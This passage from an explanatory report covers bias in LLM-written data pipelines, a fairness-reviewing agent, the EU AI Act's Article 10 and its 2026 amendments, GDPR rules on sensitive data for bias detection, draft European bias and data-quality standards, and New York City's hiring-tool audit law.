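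Bui and colleagues call this a risk of discrimination, but they didn't measure disparities in trained models. Using a sensitive column can even help, as Amir Haeri and Zweig found on the Adult income and COMPAS datasets. The more worrying result for an auditor is that every program in the sample Bui and colleagues checked by hand used the sensitive columns as ordinary inputs, without any processing for fairness.

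A general instruction to avoid bias had little effect. Explicitly forbidding sensitive columns and telling the model to think step by step worked best, but the pipelines still used them more often than the if-then rules did. Most of the models date from 2024 or 2025 and wrote the code in one attempt, so newer agents that test their own work may behave differently.

The models could recognise sensitive columns in finished pipelines about as well as in if-then rules, which suggests that a separate review might catch some problems. *Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) presents such a reviewer, the Fairness Monitor Agent. It reads another agent's code, looks for unfair treatment, and rewrites the code over several rounds.

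The reviewer judges fairness from the code alone. That may be enough to spot race in a list of features, but not to tell what happened to the lender's applicants. The line that deletes rows with missing incomes looks the same whether it removes 5% of each group or 5% of one and 30% of the other. An agent would have to run the script on the real data to find the difference.

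## Legal duties and standards for checking training data

At least in the European Union, the law will soon require some teams to run checks that many now skip. The EU's AI Act has stricter rules for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, credit, education and welfare. Article 10 covers the data that developers use to train and test these systems.

### What Article 10 requires

The European Commission's *Article 10*, as amended in July 2026, requires developers to manage their data in ways that suit the system's purpose. Many of its requirements correspond to problems described in earlier sections.

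| Requirement | A problem it could catch |
|---|---|
| Manage preparation steps such as labelling, cleaning and aggregation | A join or filter that removes more of one group |
| Set out assumptions about what the data measure | Using health care costs to measure illness |
| Examine the data for biases that could harm people or lead to illegal discrimination | Labels that repeat employers' preference for younger applicants |
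| Identify gaps in the data and how to address them | Credit files with little information about minority borrowers |
| Use data that are sufficiently representative and suit the place of use | Training mostly on American pictures for use in India |

Developers must also take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate the biases they identify. When they examine the data for bias, they should pay special attention to feedback loops, in which a system's outputs affect its later inputs. A lender has this problem if it learns about repayment only from the applicants its model approved.

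Article 10 doesn't list the subgroups to check, choose a measure or set a threshold. Its reference to illegal discrimination points to groups that EU law already protects, but developers still have to decide whether to examine combinations, such as older women from an ethnic minority. "Sufficiently representative" could mean that each group's share matches its share of the population, or that each group has enough records for an accurate model. Borza and colleagues showed that these two readings can require very different samples.

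The article also doesn't explicitly require comparing the data before and after each preparation step. A lender could therefore examine only its finished table, which doesn't show how much of any difference in label rates came from its own script.

Article 10's requirement that data be representative can also conflict with its requirement that they be as complete and free of errors as possible. In the earlier example, deleting the rows with missing incomes gave the lender a complete table, but removed far more of group B than of group A.

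### The new dates

None of this is binding yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act and entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring tools. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, the duties start on 2 August 2028. The regulation attributes the delay partly to late technical standards and partly to countries' failure to set up supervisory authorities in time.

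Systems first sold before the deadline get more lenient treatment. If a company first sells a hiring tool in November 2027, the high-risk rules won't apply to it until the company significantly changes its design. The company can still sell new copies after the deadline. This exemption gives developers a reason to launch early. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

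### Sensitive data for bias detection

An auditor can't directly compare ethnic groups without knowing each person's ethnicity. But the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, generally prohibits organisations from processing data about ethnicity, religion, health, sexual orientation and a few other sensitive subjects. This is one reason practitioners often lack the columns they need. Sex and age are not on the list, so comparing women with men is legally much easier.

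The prohibition is reasonable because an employer that records applicants' religion could use it to reject them, and a leak could expose them to harm elsewhere. But without the data, the employer may never notice that its model rejects members of one religion more often.

The GDPR allows exceptions for reasons of substantial public interest, if a law provides for them. The European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2025), reported only that some people thought this ground might cover bias detection under the AI Act. The Omnibus explicitly calls bias detection and correction a substantial public interest, and moves and widens the AI Act's permission to use sensitive data.

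| | Original Act | After the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Article 10(5) | Article 4a |
| Who may use sensitive data | Developers of high-risk systems | Developers and users of any AI system or model |
| Start | With the high-risk duties | Already in force |
| Test | Strictly necessary | Strictly necessary |

"Users" here means organisations that use a system in their work, such as a hospital that buys a diagnostic tool. The move to a different article matters because the Omnibus postponed Article 10. If the permission had stayed there, developers of hiring tools would have had to wait until December 2027 to rely on it, but they can now use it to prepare.

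The European Commission had wanted to relax the test from strict necessity to ordinary necessity, but legislators restored the stricter version, as the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains. Anyone who relies on Article 4a must also meet six conditions:

1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be good enough.
2. Technical measures limit reuse of the data and protect privacy, for example by replacing names with codes.
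3. Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access.
4. No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
5. The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
6. Its records explain why the sensitive data were strictly necessary and why other data wouldn't do.

Strict necessity may favour checking a sample. Suppose groups A and B are ethnic groups, and the lender learns the ethnicity of a random half of its 1,000 past applicants. If the removal rates are 30% in B and 5% in A, the 25-point difference would still be clear, with a margin of error of about 9 points. This sample could easily miss a 5-point difference, so the lender would have a better argument for collecting more data if it needed to detect small disparities.

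Some of the conditions make auditing harder. Read literally, the fourth prevents a company from giving an ethnicity column to an outside auditor. The fifth causes problems for a team that retrains its model every month. A repair that worked in March may not work in June, and by then the team may have deleted the data it needs to check the repair.

The permission also doesn't oblige anyone to disclose their ethnicity. If people who expect discrimination are the most likely to leave the question blank, the remaining answers will be unrepresentative. *The AI Act's debiasing exception to the GDPR*, published by the privacy association IAPP, also points out that having the data doesn't guarantee that a developer can build a non-discriminatory system.

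For organisations outside the high-risk rules, Article 4a is purely optional. It allows them to look for bias but doesn't require them to.

### Standards that fill in the details

Technical standards are supposed to turn Article 10's general terms into steps. If the European Commission approves a European standard and lists it in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a system following it meets the corresponding legal requirements. The Commission's *General FAQ* notes that this shifts the burden of proof to the authorities. Companies may comply in other ways, but they must then show that they meet the requirements.

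The first standard to gain this status is EN 18286. *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), from the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, describes it as covering how an organisation sets up and maintains a quality management system. No standard on bias or dataset quality had the same status by early December 2026.

The closest is prEN 18283, a draft on managing bias. DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the German standards body's page on the project, gives its scope as bias in any data used to build or assess a system, as well as bias from design choices such as the algorithm. The draft opened for public comment in October. According to Napolitano (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*, an opinion piece, it requires developers to:

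- identify groups at risk, starting from the list in Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which includes sex, race, religion, disability, age and sexual orientation
- choose a measure for each risk and justify the choice
- decide how much error they will tolerate before they run any tests
- record all of this in a "bias profile" in the technical documentation

This would determine which subgroups to start with, but developers would still choose the measures and thresholds. Fixing the tolerance in advance prevents a company from seeing a 12-point disparity and then deciding that 15 points is acceptable. It isn't enough if the company can still change the test groups, as the experiment by Simson and colleagues showed.

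Napolitano also reports that the draft puts the burden on developers to show that a system is acceptable. This matters most for small groups. Suppose a lender tolerates an equal opportunity difference of up to 10 points, and a test on a small group finds a difference of 4 points with a margin of error of 9. The true difference could plausibly be between 5 points in the other direction and 13 points. The model would pass if it were presumed fair, because chance could explain the 4 points, but it would fail if the lender had to show that the difference was within the limit, because the true difference could exceed 10. The lender would then have a reason to collect more records from the small group, though it might be tempted to merge the group with a larger one instead.

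A second draft, prEN 18284, deals more directly with data preparation. According to DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* entry for the project, it is meant to set requirements for collecting and preparing datasets and provide ways to measure whether they are representative, relevant, complete and correct. These measures could largely define what "sufficiently representative" means in practice.

Two sets of international standards are already available. ISO/IEC TS 12791 describes ways to reduce unwanted bias throughout a system's life, but only for classification and regression (predicting categories and numbers). Its contents list (ISO/IEC, 2024) includes identifying the people affected, choosing data sources and setting acceptance criteria. The ISO/IEC 5259 series covers data quality more generally. Part 2 deals with measures, Part 3 with managing quality, and Part 4 includes guidance on labelling.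 Genorma's *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-3* (2024) notes that Part 3 doesn't set out detailed methods or metrics. An organisation could therefore follow Part 3's quality process without ever comparing subgroups.

ETSI, another European standards organisation, has published 18 metrics for data quality in AI. Markovic (2026), in *18 ways to check whether data can be trusted for AI*, reports that tests on real datasets found gender bias and privacy risks.

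STANDING Together, an international project on bias in medical datasets, published 29 recommendations for people who create or use these datasets. Creators should describe who is in the data, who is missing and why, and how they recorded characteristics such as ethnicity. Users should decide in advance which groups could be at risk in their setting, then check how well the system works for those groups. A hospital that received the creators' description might have learned about a county filter that no test of the finished model could reveal. But the recommendations are voluntary, and a description helps only if its author knows why patients are missing.

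| Document | Subject | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286:2026 | Quality management | Published and listed in the Official Journal |
| prEN 18283 | Managing bias | Draft, released for comment in October |
| prEN 18284 | Dataset quality and governance | In development at the last available update, in July |
| ISO/IEC TS 12791:2024 | Reducing unwanted bias | Published, voluntary |
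| ISO/IEC 5259 series | Data quality | Published, voluntary |
| STANDING Together | Health datasets | Published in December 2024, voluntary |

The July update comes from the Luxembourg government's Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026).

Haste could affect the quality of the European standards. Under an exceptional rule described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a draft that gets a positive response at the comment stage can skip the final vote, and the drafters deal with the comments in the next version. If the bias standard takes this route, companies may have to work with a first version that has known faults. The European Ombudsman also called in November for more transparency in how the organisations develop these standards (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards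 for AI*, 2026).

### New York City's test of outputs

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 of 2021 in July 2023. Under the law, an employer that uses an automated tool to help choose whom to hire or promote must have an independent auditor test the tool every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

For each group, the auditor computes the share of people the tool selects and divides it by the share for the most selected group. For tools that give scores, the auditor instead uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The tests cover sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two, but not age or disability. The law sets no pass mark and doesn't require the auditor to look at the training data.

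This catches disparities that a check of the labels would miss. The New York audit would report a ratio of 0.5 for the earlier model, which approved half of group A and all of group B despite equal base rates.

The audit would miss the problem in the steady-job table, because equal approval rates give a perfect ratio of 1. An employer also couldn't tell from a low ratio whether to repair the labels, restore deleted rows or change the model.

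The audit also does not cover people who never reach the tool. Napolitano describes an investigation of Facebook in France, where women made up 93% of the people who saw ads for preschool teacher jobs but 6% of those who saw ads for mechanic jobs. A tool that then selected equal shares of the women and men who applied to be mechanics would still have a ratio of 1. The auditor may also leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data.

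Article 10 has the opposite weakness, because a developer could examine its data carefully and still create a disparity through its choice of model or cut-off. The draft bias standard would reduce this risk by requiring tests of both data and outputs, though it recommends but does not require testing what happens to people once the system is in use.

The two laws also differ in who does the checking and who sees the results. New York requires an independent auditor and a public summary. Napolitano notes that in the EU, developers assess most high-risk systems themselves, and that the bias profile would go to authorities but not to the people affected. An applicant in Paris would therefore have no right to see in advance which measure of fairness the developer had chosen or how large a disparity it would accept.
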